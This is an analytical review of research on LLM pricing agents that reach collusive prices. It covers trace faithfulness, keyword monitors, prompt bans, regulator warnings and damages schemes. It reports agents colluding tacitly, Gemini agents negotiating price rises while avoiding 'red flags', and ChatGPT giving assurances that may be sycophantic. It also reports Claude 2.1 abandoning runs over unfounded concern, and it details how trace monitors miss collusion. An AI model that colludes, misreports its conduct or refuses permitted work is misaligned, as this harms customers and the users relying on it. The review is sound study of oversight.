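1. A separate model, Qwen-2.5 32B, reads each trace and lists every claim that one thing affects another. It can choose from eight variables: the agent's own price, sales, profit and market share, the competitor's price and sales, the agent's long-term strategy, and the risk of a price war.
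2. Claims that appear in at least 5 of the 300 rounds become links in a "stated" graph.
3. Statistical tests on the market data produce a second, "behavioural" graph. The main one, a Granger test, checks whether past values of one variable help to predict another.
4. A score measures how well the two graphs agree on four variables: both firms' prices, and the agent's own sales and profit.

If J is the share of all links that appear in both graphs, and φ is the share of these common links that point the same way, the score is

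C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

GPT-5 had the best match, with J = 0.917 and φ = 0.935 for a score of 0.937, but it also priced above the Nash level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, had the second-lowest score of the nine, 0.678. Lee and Park conclude that a regulator could not rely on reading traces alone to detect collusion.

GPT-5's lead depends partly on the share of rounds in which a claim must appear before it counts. If the minimum is 20 per cent, Qwen-2.5 14B scores higher than GPT-5 (0.777 against 0.765).

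A more serious problem is that most of the possible links give little evidence of an agent's motives. In this market, the demand formula makes sales rise when the price falls. An agent that writes this down has described the market correctly but not explained why it chose its price. The two variables closest to collusion, long-term strategy and price-war risk, drop out before the scoring because the market data contain nothing to compare them with.

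Stable prices also make the score misleading. In the three-firm markets, Lee and Park recorded which competitors each trace mentioned and compared this with Granger links between the firms' prices. In one run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, every agent mentioned both of its competitors, making six directed links, but the prices showed only one. In the run they plot for this model, prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. The Granger test can detect little when prices barely move, even if every firm is watching the others and would respond to a cut. GPT-5's plotted run included a price war and a recovery, which gave the test plenty of price movement to analyse.

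Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, avoid this problem by forcing a price cut. They copy a running market, make one firm in the copy cut its price by 10 per cent, and compare its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. On average, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a seller maximising only current profit would have matched about 37 per cent of it. GPT-5.2 also mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, so these mentions had some basis in its behaviour. Open models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses but did not retaliate. This is a better test of whether a trace accurately describes punishment, although GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

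### Reading intent from keywords

Lee and Park's other test concerns intent, which is closer to the question of recognition. They used keywords to label each trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They also labelled the agent's price in the same round by comparing it with the competitor's previous price. A lower price counted as competitive, a higher one as cooperative, and one within a small tolerance of the competitor's as neutral.

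For each duopoly run, Lee and Park compared the share of traces under each label with the share of prices under each label. They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.029 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.096, the two lowest values. Lee and Park take this to mean that when these models state cooperative intent, they also price cooperatively. GPT-5 scored 0.232. Most of the open models scored between 0.333 and 0.463, and none of their traces contained cooperative language. The open model Mistral 7B scored lower, at 0.226.

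The price labels, however, do not measure collusion. Two agents that both hold the monopoly price of 1.92 are labelled neutral in every round, as are two agents that both sell at cost. If one agent stays at 1.95 and the other at 1.90, the first may count as cooperative and the second as competitive, although both are close to the monopoly price. Both agents count as cooperative only if each charges more than the other did in the previous round, so their combined price must rise. This could not continue for long, because the prompt limited prices to 4.00.

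This changes what the Claude models' low scores can mean. Suppose an agent matched its competitor's price in all 300 rounds and its traces were all either cooperative or neutral. A divergence of 0.096 would then mean that about 18 per cent of the traces were cooperative, and 0.029 would mean about 6 per cent. The more stable the prices, the more of the traces must have been neutral to produce such low scores. Lee and Park do not report these shares, so it is unclear how often the Claude agents expressed cooperative intent.

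The measure also ignores timing. An agent could write cooperatively but undercut in the first half of a run, then write competitively but charge more than its competitor in the second half. Its totals would match, even though its words contradicted its price in every round.

The keyword labels may also be unreliable. An agent that holds a price of 1.92 "to stay competitive" could be mislabelled, and Lee and Park report no check of the labels against human judgement. They did check the model that extracted causal claims, using 40 traces from GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5 32B, but none from the Claude models. The labelling method can change results considerably. In a study of other tasks, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a keyword detector classed 74.4 per cent of 10,276 cases as faithful, compared with 82.6 per cent for a combination of keywords and model judges and 69.7 per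 cent for a stricter model judge.

### An honest trace may not recognise a problem

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness would not show whether an agent recognised collusion. For example, an agent might write, "They hold at 1.92 as long as I do, so I will hold." If that is why it holds, the trace is faithful, and it describes coordination. But it doesn't show that the agent sees anything wrong with the arrangement or knows that economists call it tacit collusion. An agent that adds "this may be a legal risk" has recognised more, but its account of its pricing is no more accurate.

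Lee and Park draw a similar distinction when they write that oversight must also recognise "faithful reasoning that transparently reports anticompetitive behavior". This is a useful warning to anyone who monitors traces only for deception. But none of the measurements covers whether the agents named collusion, so this does not establish that they failed to. The eight variables include no term for collusion, agreement or the law, and the three intent labels record only whether the agent sounded cooperative. If an agent had written "we are colluding", the trace might have counted as cooperative, with no separate record of the statement.

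The paper's appendices contain neither the keyword list nor any sample traces, so they do not settle the matter. With one trace per agent per round, the duopolies alone would have produced 39,600 traces. The model that extracted causal claims also had to copy a quotation for each one, so Lee and Park should have many sentences they could publish. Until they do, "without flagging it" is best read as their description of the traces, not as a measured result. Any mention of antitrust in GPT-5's hidden reasoning would also be missing from their data.

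A cooperative tone may reveal little, as traces from a similar pricing game show. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an agent set up to value future profits decided to keep its price at $1.65, "avoiding price wars with the opponent", whose price was around $1.60. Lee and Park's method would probably label this price cooperative because it is higher than the opponent's, and it might give the text the same label. On the four-degree scale of recognition, the text counts only as strategic talk.

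### Counting the word "collusion"

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026; not the Lee who co-authored *Faithful yet Collusive*) does count strategic terms in the agents' notes. Lee ran markets with four firms and no communication. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and wrote a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each, which it received again in the next round. Lee searched 44,000 plan-and-insight pairs per model for ten strategic terms, one of which covered "collusion" and forms of "collude". The table shows the percentage of pairs that contained three of the terms, along with the collusiveness index in markets where all four firms used the same model.

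| Model | "Collude" or "collusion" | "Cooperate" or "coordinate" | "Price war" | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23.2 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.8 | 46.4 | 3.9 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 33.9 | 24.0 | 52.8 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | −0.15 |

Three of the four models used the word often, although the prompt did not mention collusion or coordination, so pricing agents do not always avoid it. Lee and Park also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of its traces in their experiment may well contain the word too. However, the two set-ups differ, and a longer price history and notes from earlier rounds may have made a pattern easier to notice.

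The count does not show how often agents applied the word to themselves. A note that said "avoid collusion" or accused rivals of colluding would also match. Because agents saw their old notes again, one remark could recur for many rounds. The count could also have missed agents naming the conduct in other terms, because Lee did not search for "cartel", "price-fixing", "antitrust" or "illegal".

Some of the notes do mention collusion. According to Lee, DeepSeek agents described the prices they settled on as tacit collusion, both in runs that ended between 1.6 and 2.2, well above the four-firm Nash price of 1.33, and in runs that ended between 1.21 and 1.43, where prices were roughly competitive. The label was wrong about half the time, so a monitor that searched for it would have raised many false alarms. It would also have found almost nothing in GPT-5-nano's notes, although that model's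 prices drifted above the monopoly price in 14 of 20 runs. Customers in those runs paid more than a cartel would have charged, but Lee does not regard the drift as collusion.

None of this amounts to flagging. The agents had to reply with a price, a plan and an insight and "nothing else", which left no obvious place for a warning. They could still have refused to set a price, which the program would have recorded as an unreadable reply. Lee found no unreadable replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini in 44,000 pricing rounds each, although both models wrote about collusion in more than a fifth of those rounds.

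In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez did give their agents a way to report problems. In duopolies under a simulated regulator, three models produced private notes, a public justification and a separate self-disclosure flag. The flag was the clearest of these outputs, but none of them reliably showed how an agent had understood the regulator's rule. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, treated the price cap as a limit to stay just below, and its prices remained supracompetitive under every form of oversight.

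## Agents asked about collusion, told not to collude or faced with damages

A seller worried about antitrust law can ask a model about it before letting it set prices. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers or form a cartel if it helped with their prices. ChatGPT replied, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel." It added that setting prices together with competitors is illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions. By then, the GPT-4 agents in their experiment had priced well above the Nash level.

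The answer is correct as a statement of the law. It concerns prices set in collaboration with competitors, and the GPT-4 agents never contacted theirs. But a merchant who asks this question probably also wants to know whether the agent will keep prices high alongside a rival's agent, which the answer doesn't address. Fish and colleagues imagine several merchants who each receive the same assurance and let agents set their prices. Customers could then pay collusive prices even though every merchant acted in good faith.

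The answer also doesn't affect later prices, because a pricing agent that runs on the same model has no record that anyone asked. Even within one conversation, a model may predict its own conduct badly. Fish and colleagues did not ask their agents to report their strategies, because Manning, Zhu and Horton had found in 2024 that language models do so unreliably. Fish and colleagues also suggest that ChatGPT's assurance is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One screenshot is weak evidence for that, since most of the answer would be correct whoever asked.

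Claude 2.1 made the opposite mistake when it abandoned two of its three single-seller runs over possible price manipulation. To apply the law rather than just state it, an agent has to check whether it has a rival, whether the two have agreed on anything, and whether its own price depends on the rival's restraint. ChatGPT had no market in which to check any of this.

### A ban on collusion in the pricing prompt

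If the rule is in the pricing prompt, the agent reads it every time it sets a price and doesn't have to remember it. Riemer, Tosato and colleagues tested prompts like this in the usual two-firm market in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Their main agent was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It had no plans or insights files, but before setting each price it wrote a reasoning trace that averaged thousands of tokens.

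Each prompt had 20 runs of 300 periods, and the averages cover all 300. Each firm started every run at a random price within 0.05 of the Nash price, so that the researchers could see whether the agents moved away from competition.

The only goal in the basic prompt was the highest long-run profit. The version with the ban added that it was "imperative that you avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". One longer version included a warning that fines or penalties "could be catastrophic" for the user's business. Another included a passage based on Wikipedia's account of cartels. The passage described collusion as illegal but also listed what a cartel needs to work, such as punishing members who break the agreement and avoiding inspection by competition authorities.

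Riemer and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a far more capable OpenAI model. The table gives average prices and the collusiveness index, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Prompt | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek index | GPT-5.4 price | GPT-5.4 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.442 ± 0.136 | 1.554 ± 0.068 | 0.202 ± 0.160 |
| Ban on collusion | 1.900 ± 0.183 | 0.188 ± 0.283 | 1.474 ± 0.015 | 0.000 ± 0.041 |
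| Ban and penalties | 1.957 ± 0.188 | 0.211 ± 0.269 | 1.474 ± 0.015 | 0.000 ± 0.042 |
| Ban and cartel passage | 2.068 ± 0.209 | 0.013 ± 0.350 | 1.474 ± 0.014 | 0.001 ± 0.039 |

After Riemer and colleagues told the DeepSeek agents not to collude, the agents charged customers more but earned less profit, which the researchers call "the worst of both worlds". The agents even charged more than those openly told to collude, whose price was 1.782, although chance could explain this difference. If both firms had held a price of 1.90, each would have earned about 33.70 per period, but the agents with the plain ban earned 24.44, so their prices must have varied a great deal between firms, periods or runs.

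Riemer and colleagues also conclude that tacit collusion persisted despite the ban, but their figures clearly show only that high prices persisted. They measure collusion by profit, and with the plain ban the interval for the index runs from about −0.10 to 0.47. That range includes both zero and the 0.442 of agents without a ban, so the ban may have ended the collusion, reduced it or done nothing. The researchers themselves attribute the high prices to less rational pricing, and suggest that the extra text in the prompt confused the model.

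The same model also had trouble with simpler goals. When told to maximise demand, which calls for low prices, it charged 1.839, more than when told to maximise profit. Without a competitor, it earned 59.77 per period when told to maximise demand and 48.70 when told to maximise profit. Results from such an unreliable model are weak evidence of how an agent that understood a ban on collusion would respond to it.

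GPT-5.4 is the better test, and its prices fell to the Nash level under each version of the ban. Riemer and colleagues nonetheless state in their conference slides that prompts against collusion either change little or push prices up towards monopoly levels. That is true of the DeepSeek model but not of GPT-5.4, and they acknowledge in the paper that such prompts can work better with other models.

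It is unclear how GPT-5.4 complied with the bans. It never saw the demand formula, so it could not calculate the Nash price directly, yet its average price was within about 0.001 of it under all three bans. The random opening prices also averaged the Nash price, about 1.47, so GPT-5.4 could have ended up there by treating the ban as a reason to leave those prices alone, without working out what competition required. Starting some runs at the monopoly price of 1.92 would help to test this, because an agent that competes would cut its price, while one that keeps its opening price would charge the monopoly price despite a ban on collusion.

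### What the traces contain about the ban

Each DeepSeek prompt produced about 12,000 traces, but Riemer and colleagues do not report whether the agents discussed the ban in them, weighed it against profit or ignored it. If the agents repeatedly mentioned the ban and then recommended 1.90, that would suggest they knew the rule but failed to apply it, whereas if they never mentioned it, they may have overlooked it in the prompt.

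The paper prints a few short excerpts from traces without stating which prompts they came from. In one, which another model had judged collusive, the agent wrote that "when both of us set the same price, we both get consistent profits". This comes close to describing coordination. In another, the agent decided that "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price". Riemer and colleagues call these textbook examples of collusion, but competing shops also match each other's prices, and neither excerpt mentions collusion.

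The ban could also serve as evidence of the firm's intent. Riemer and colleagues note that an investigator would look first at the instructions a firm gave its agent. A firm that had used the longest ban could show a prompt full of warnings about cartels, even though its customers had paid 2.07 on average. They therefore argue that regulators should certify pricing agents by testing the prices the agents set. The test would have to check prices as well as profits, because an agent with the cartel passage scored almost zero on the collusiveness index.

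Riemer and colleagues discuss the objection that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a competitor's price. They reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain, and that this reason disappears if software can sustain it reliably. Their reply therefore depends on how well software colludes, and GPT-5.4's index without any ban was a modest 0.202, while the DeepSeek model's erratic prices under the ban left its firms worse off.

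### Telling agents that the government is watching

In a separate test with three versions, Riemer and colleagues left out the ban and told the DeepSeek agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts, or both for collusion.

To see whether this changed the agents' writing, the researchers gave the traces to the same small DeepSeek model and asked whether the agent was colluding. They recorded the probability the model gave to "Yes" as its next word, and separately had it rate the likelihood of collusion from 1 to 10.

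| Prompt | Price | Index | Probability of "Yes" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 | 34.3% | 3.42 |
| Behaviour monitored | 1.619 | 0.278 | 34.3% | 3.42 |
| Thoughts monitored | 1.716 | 0.439 | 35.0% | 3.44 |
| Both monitored | 1.566 | 0.278 | 34.5% | 3.42 |
| Openly told to collude | 1.782 | 0.611 | 42.0% | 6.35 |

Monitoring had at most a modest effect on prices and almost none on ratings of how collusive the traces appeared. The ratings were sensitive to some changes, since they rose clearly when the prompt called for collusion. But they do not measure whether an agent mentioned the government, so an agent could have written "we are being watched" in every trace without affecting its rating.

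The clearest mismatch between prices and ratings came with a prompt that encouraged cooperation and warned against price wars without using the word "collude". When Riemer and colleagues added that the government was monitoring the agents' thoughts, the index rose from 0.323 to 0.621, while the probability of "Yes" rose only from 35.8 to 35.9 per cent. A reader of the traces might therefore have missed a large change in conduct. But this was one of nine comparisons with monitoring, and none of the other eight showed a similar jump, so the result could be due to chance.

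Riemer and colleagues also tried real deductions from profit. They made another copy of the model a "warden" that could fine both firms, and told it to bring prices down while fining as little as possible. With the basic profit prompt, the fines took 4.2 per cent of profits and the average price fell only from 1.669 to 1.641. In a market with three firms, the price rose from 1.551 to 1.629. Fines this small leave high prices profitable, so the experiment is a weak test of whether agents respond to penalties.

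### Damages that grow with the overcharge

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested a stronger penalty. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, a larger model, with the same profit and undercutting prompts and the same plans and insights files as the GPT-4 agents of Fish and colleagues. Garra ran each of the following arrangements seven times with each prompt:

- A warning told the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties".
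- A damages scheme reduced the profits that agents saw when prices stayed above the Nash level. Nobody told the agents about it.
- A third seller joined the market and set random prices close to the two-firm Nash price.

The warning goes further than section 1 of the Sherman Act and Article 101, neither of which prohibits high prices in themselves. An agent that took the warning literally would have reason to avoid high prices even without an agreement.

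The damages scheme draws on a 2005 model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price that a cartel eventually settles on, whereas damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra's version works in four steps:

1. Measure overpricing on a scale from the Nash price (0) to the monopoly price (1): z = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).
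2. From period 25, calculate a probability of detection, φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × max(0, average z over the last 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × any rise in z since the last period. It cannot exceed 1.
3. Update each firm's damages: X = 0.9 × previous X + 0.15 × max(0, own price − 1.473) × units sold.
4. Show the agent a profit reduced by φ × X.

If both firms hold the monopoly price for a long time, the detection probability settles at 0.66 and each firm's damages at about 24.75, so each loses about 16.3 per period on average. This reduces each firm's profit from 33.75 to 17.4, which is less than the 22.29 it would earn at the Nash price. At a steady price of 1.65, however, each firm keeps about 26.9, so the scheme still rewards moderate coordination.

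Garra's index measures price instead of profit, so the table gives average prices over the last 50 periods and the number of runs that ended above the Nash price. Garra's recalculated Nash price with the third seller is 1.389.

| Arrangement | Profit prompt: price | Runs above Nash | Undercutting prompt: price | Runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.730 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | 2 of 7 |
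| Warning | 1.582 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | 4 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.508 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | 0 of 7 |

With the profit prompt, the warning removed more than half of the premium over the Nash price, and the damages removed about 86 per cent of it. Agents facing damages charged well below 1.65, so they gave up more of the overcharge than the scheme required. They may have been reacting to falling profits without finding the new most profitable price.

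Adding a third seller had the largest effect, although that setup included no legal language or penalty. Garra cautions that an extra firm also takes customers from the other two, so part of the drop in prices comes from ordinary competition.

When agents had the undercutting prompt, prices rose slightly under both the warning (by 0.055) and the damages (by 0.034). The rise under the damages is probably chance, because firms pricing below the Nash price accumulate no damages and so had no reason to charge more. The rise under the warning could be chance too. Garra describes the results as exploratory, and tests the difference between the two prompts within each arrangement but reports no test of the warning against no warning.

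### Antitrust language in the plans

The warning led agents to write about the law. Garra grouped the 57,225 sentences from the plans by meaning, and some groups contained explicit language about antitrust compliance. These groups were about equally common under both prompts. Fish and colleagues found no such group in the plans of GPT-4 agents that had received no warning.

Garra gives neither a count nor an example, so it is unclear what the agents did with the warning. An agent that planned to "stay within competitive limits" would be treating the law as a rule, while one that planned to "stay below the level that triggers penalties" would be treating it as a cost to set against profit. A sentence that only repeated the warning might not affect the price.

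Six of the seven runs with the profit prompt still ended above the Nash price. The agents' plans in these runs still emphasised stable, profitable prices and the competitor's commitment to them. Some agents may have written about both compliance and coordination in the same plan, but confirming this would require matching the sentences to individual agents.

Garra also reports that sentences mentioning price wars fell from 1,610 without a regulator to 503 with the warning and 670 with the damages. Most of this drop may be due to fewer runs, because the 1,610 appears to cover all 42 runs of Garra's original experiment, while each regulatory arrangement had 14. If so, agents wrote about 38 such sentences per run without a regulator, 36 with the warning and 48 with the damages. Only adding the third seller clearly reduced the number, to about 11 per run.

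### Paying damages without noticing them

The agents under the damages scheme were given no warning, so any mention of a penalty would have come from their own reading of the figures. Garra searched their plans for terms such as "penalty", "fine" and "regulat" and found no clear evidence that they had noticed a regulator. Most matches were about sales lost to a cheaper competitor or were accidental, such as "fine" inside "refine".

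In one of the printed matches, an agent seems to have paid damages and mistaken them for the effect of being undercut. In round 168, this agent, which had the profit prompt, charged $1.70 against its competitor's $1.69, earned $26.16 and called the result a "severe penalty for being undercut". At those prices, the demand formula gives it sales of 42.7 units and a profit of $29.89, about $3.73 more than it earned. The $29.89 already accounts for the loss from being undercut by one cent, which is only about $0.53. Garra's damages formula, applied to steady prices at this level, gives a deduction of about $3.68, close to the missing amount.

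The undercut may explain why round 168 was less profitable than the rounds just before it, which the damages had presumably reduced as well, but it cannot explain the missing $3.73. The agent had enough information to notice the gap, since it knew its unit cost and the number of units sold. Another plan from the same arrangement correctly estimated that a one-cent price difference changed sales by about one unit, so these agents could read market data closely. In this case the damages acted as a cost, which the agent attributed to its competitor.

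In another plan from the damages runs, "self-regulation" refers to the market's tendency to return to a certain price. The agent concluded that this tendency made "continued cooperation the most reliable strategy for profit maximization". On the four-degree scale, that describes coordination without naming it. Garra found similar language about stable coordination around $1.47, the competitive price, so an agent may write about cooperation even when customers are not overpaying.

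Anto and Vazquez describe a similar misattribution. In its notes, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the simulated regulator's intervention as its own discovery about the market.

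## Duopoly agents that can talk to each other and voice concern about collusion

When pricing agents can write to a rival, they sometimes raise collusion themselves. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026), who both work at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ran a two-firm pricing game and report that their agents began "mimicking concerns about collusion" once they could exchange messages. The messages they print use the word "collusion" freely, while the printed sentences from GPT-4's plans never use it. But most of the messages that reject collusion also suggest some other way to coordinate prices.

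### The market and the instructions

Each firm's product costs $2 per unit to make. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = 1400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

units per round, and firm 2's sales follow in the same way. The Nash price is $6, at which each firm earns $3,200 per round. The monopoly price is $8, at which each earns $3,600. The agents saw prices, sales and profits from the last 20 rounds, and every 20 rounds they revised their strategy using summaries of a longer history.

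Neves and Bussmann used two models from late 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google and Sabiá-3 from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, which adapted it to Brazilian Portuguese. They report results for Gemini in English and Portuguese, and for Sabiá-3 in Portuguese only.

The neutral prompt told agents to maximise profit. The active prompt also encouraged them to "actively explore" their price to earn more. In a third version, agents with the active prompt could talk before setting each price. The instructions encouraged them to discuss anything that might raise their profit, and they could ask questions and try to influence each other's pricing. They also saw transcripts of their earlier conversations. The article's description of the prompts includes no instruction for or against collusion.

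A basic run in Neves and Bussmann's study lasted 400 rounds, but they do not state how many runs they made. They write that they chose "representative runs", and their tables appear to describe one run for each combination of model, language and prompt. If so, any difference between two rows of a table could be due to chance.

### Lower prices with messages than without

Without messages, median prices under the neutral prompt were all above the Nash price: $6.80 and $6.20 for the two Gemini firms in English, $7.10 and $7.00 for Gemini in Portuguese, and $7.49 and $7.36 for Sabiá-3. However, the English-language Gemini firms earned about $3,178 each on average, slightly less than they would have at the Nash price, because their prices swung widely.

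Only agents with the active prompt could send messages, so the table compares agents given that prompt with and without messaging. The median prices are from the article. The average prices are calculated from the average sales in its annex, and the collusiveness index from the average profits.

| Model and language | Messages | Median prices | Average price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | No | $7.30, $7.30 | $7.00 | 0.43 |
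| Gemini, English | Yes | $6.79, $6.82 | $6.19 | −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | No | $8.30, $8.30 | $7.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Yes | $4.95, $5.44 | $5.36 | −1.18 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | No | $7.01, $8.90 | $7.90 | 0.28 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Yes | $7.02, $7.21 | $6.55 | −0.25 |

In all three comparisons, the average price was lower when the agents could talk, and profits fell below the Nash level. These results contradict Neves and Bussmann's statements that supracompetitive prices emerged in every scenario and that, with messages, Gemini achieved higher prices and profits in Portuguese than in English. In their table, Gemini's Portuguese prices are below $6. These prices are unlikely to be misprints, because putting them into the demand formula gives sales of 954 and 807 units, close to the medians of 951 and 805 in the annex.

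Gemini charged more in Portuguese than in English under both prompts when the agents couldn't exchange messages, and less when they could. Neves and Bussmann attribute such differences to linguistic context, but single runs can't show whether language or chance caused them.

The averages also understate later prices because, according to Neves and Bussmann, agents that could talk took about 150 rounds to settle above the Nash price. If the English-language Gemini firms stayed below $6 for 150 of 400 rounds, at least four-fifths of their later prices must have been at or above the median of about $6.80. Those agents would have ended up well above the competitive level, regardless of any concerns they had voiced.

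The two firms' prices also moved almost in step. Average profit in this market depends partly on how closely the firms' prices rise and fall together, so the correlation between their prices can be inferred from the published figures. It is about 0.98 for the English-language Gemini firms with messages and about 0.77 for the neutral English-language firms without messages. A shared slow climb from low prices would explain some of this, but there is no sign that talking about collusion made the firms price more independently.

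### An earlier simulation in which talk raised prices

The market and much of the code come from an older experiment, *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (Han, Wu and Xiao, 2023). It used GPT-4, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Without messages, the agents settled at around $7. In the one run with conversation throughout, prices came close to the monopoly price of $8 after about 1,000 of its 1,200 rounds.

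The GPT-4 agents began openly discussing pricing strategies within the first 20 rounds. They often told each other about price changes before making them, which Han and colleagues believe built trust and made a price war less likely. Han and colleagues do not mention any reluctance to collude in their description of the conversations. The prompt included an instruction not to say anything related to "AI", which may have discouraged the standard refusals that begin with "as an AI model".

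Communication sped up collusion in that experiment. Prices stabilised between $6 and $8 within 50 rounds with messages, compared with more than 300 without. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions (2025)* also found higher asking prices when sellers could send messages. Neves and Bussmann instead found slower convergence, and suggest that different prompts and models may explain why their results differ from those of Han and colleagues.

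### What the agents wrote about collusion

All the messages that Neves and Bussmann print are in English and come from Gemini agents with the active prompt. They report similar results with Sabiá-3 and with Gemini in Portuguese, but print no messages from either. The Portuguese-language Gemini messages would be particularly useful because only those agents had median prices below the competitive level.

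The table covers every printed passage that raises the subject of collusion and classifies each by the four degrees of recognition. A passage counts as naming if the agent applies the label to what the firms are doing or to something the agent proposes or invites.

| Round | Raised by | Content | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Firm 1 | Asks whether firm 2 has considered "price collusion"; both then agree on small price rises | Naming |
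| 25 | Firm 1 | Asks about "tacit collusion in this game"; both call it a natural outcome but reject explicit collusion | Naming |
| 33 | Firm 2 | Suggests sharing price thresholds "without explicit collusion"; firm 1 accepts | Describing coordination |
| 34 | Firm 2 | Asks about "potential collusion" and a price that would maximise combined profits | Naming |
| 51 | Firm 2 | Suggests "tacit collusion" in which neither firm undercuts; firm 1 wants to explore prices alone first | Naming |
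| 80 | Firm 1 | Denies suggesting explicit collusion and proposes "a mutual understanding of market dynamics" | Describing coordination |
| 119 | Firm 1 | Rules out explicit collusion but sees mutual benefit in knowing each other's strategies | Describing coordination |
| 119 | Firm 2 | Warns that sharing price information "could be interpreted as collusion" | Naming |
| 369 | Firm 2 | Calls tacit collusion "interesting" and agrees that the firms' behaviour may be converging | Naming |

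None of these passages counts as flagging, because they are all messages to the rival. The agents had to give their price as a bare number, which left no obvious place to warn the user. None of the printed messages mentions the law, a regulator or a fine. The closest are firm 2's remark in round 34 that collusion is "implicitly discouraged" and its wish in round 119 to avoid "raising any red flags". The article doesn't describe any such discouragement in the prompts, so the model may have picked up the idea in training.

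The exchange in round 17 goes furthest towards an agreement. After mentioning price collusion, firm 1 wrote that "a more subtle approach is preferable" and proposed that both firms limit their next price change to between $0.05 and $0.10. Firm 2 accepted the range but also allowed changes of up to $0.15 if the firm making the change explained it in the next round. The agents had set aside "direct price collusion" and then negotiated price increases and a rule for deviations. This is explicit collusion by the usual definition, and it is much closer than parallel pricing to what competition law forbids.

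In their legal discussion, Neves and Bussmann point to round 25 rather than this exchange. Firm 2 announced a "very small price increase" in that round, and they ask whether such messages could amount to a concerted practice. In *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*, the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's announcement of the publication, project founder Thibault Schrepel describes the result as a drift into tacit collusion. That description fits the runs without messages better than it fits round 17.

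Some of the agents' objections to collusion are about profit rather than whether collusion is allowed. In round 25, firm 2 wrote that explicit collusion "could lead to suboptimal outcomes" compared with individual adjustments. This is mistaken, since perfect collusion would earn each firm $400 more per round than competition. Firm 2 was also inconsistent. In round 33 it wanted to avoid explicit collusion, but in round 34 it asked whether the firms could settle on the price with the highest combined profit.

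Neves and Bussmann plot the run's prices but do not match them to individual messages, so it is unclear how prices changed after each message or whether the firms made the increases they agreed on in round 17. All but the last of the printed passages come from roughly the first 150 rounds, before prices had settled above $6. In round 369, the agents were still discussing tacit collusion, and firm 2 still wanted to test price changes that might raise its own profit.

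### Mimicked concern or a reason to act

Neves and Bussmann do not define "mimicking". The word could refer to where the language comes from. Gemini was presumably trained on many texts in which business people deny colluding, and it may reproduce those phrases when a conversation turns to prices. But a copied phrase can still affect what an agent does, as the sentences inserted into GPT-4's plans did.

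Neves and Bussmann write that the mimicked concerns about price wars and collusion explain why prices rose more slowly. This explanation seems to assume that the concerns influenced the agents' pricing and were not only words.

A simpler explanation is that the agents had agreed to move slowly. At $0.05 to $0.10 per round, a price takes 10 to 20 rounds to rise by a dollar. Small steps might reflect concern about collusion, but they might also be a way to test how customers react. The long transcripts the agents had to read might have affected their prices too. Runs with and without messages differ in all of these ways, so comparing them can't separate the effects.

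A better test would adapt the implantation experiment of Fish and colleagues by deleting only the sentences that express concern about collusion. If the agents then charged more, those sentences had been keeping prices down. Adding the same sentences to conversations that lacked them would test whether they lower prices.

Even a lower price would be hard to interpret. Suppose firm 1 offers to hold its price at $8. Firm 2 would earn $3,600 in that round by also charging $8, but $4,050 by charging $6.50. It might choose $6.50 because it refuses to collude or because it wants to cheat firm 1. The private strategies that agents revised every 20 rounds could help distinguish these motives, because the rival did not read them, but Neves and Bussmann do not print any. They suggest that future studies ask agents to explain their reasoning after setting each price.

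Explicitly telling agents to avoid collusion can lower prices substantially. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, researchers gave agents this instruction without explaining how to follow it. Agents that valued only current profit then charged about 1.05, close to unit cost and 28 per cent below the Nash price. In another setup, where agents had less data, prices ended only 2 per cent below the Nash price. The agents that priced near cost went further than competition requires, so they may have misunderstood the instruction, but it clearly influenced them. Neves and Bussmann report no comparable change after their Gemini agents ruled out explicit collusion.

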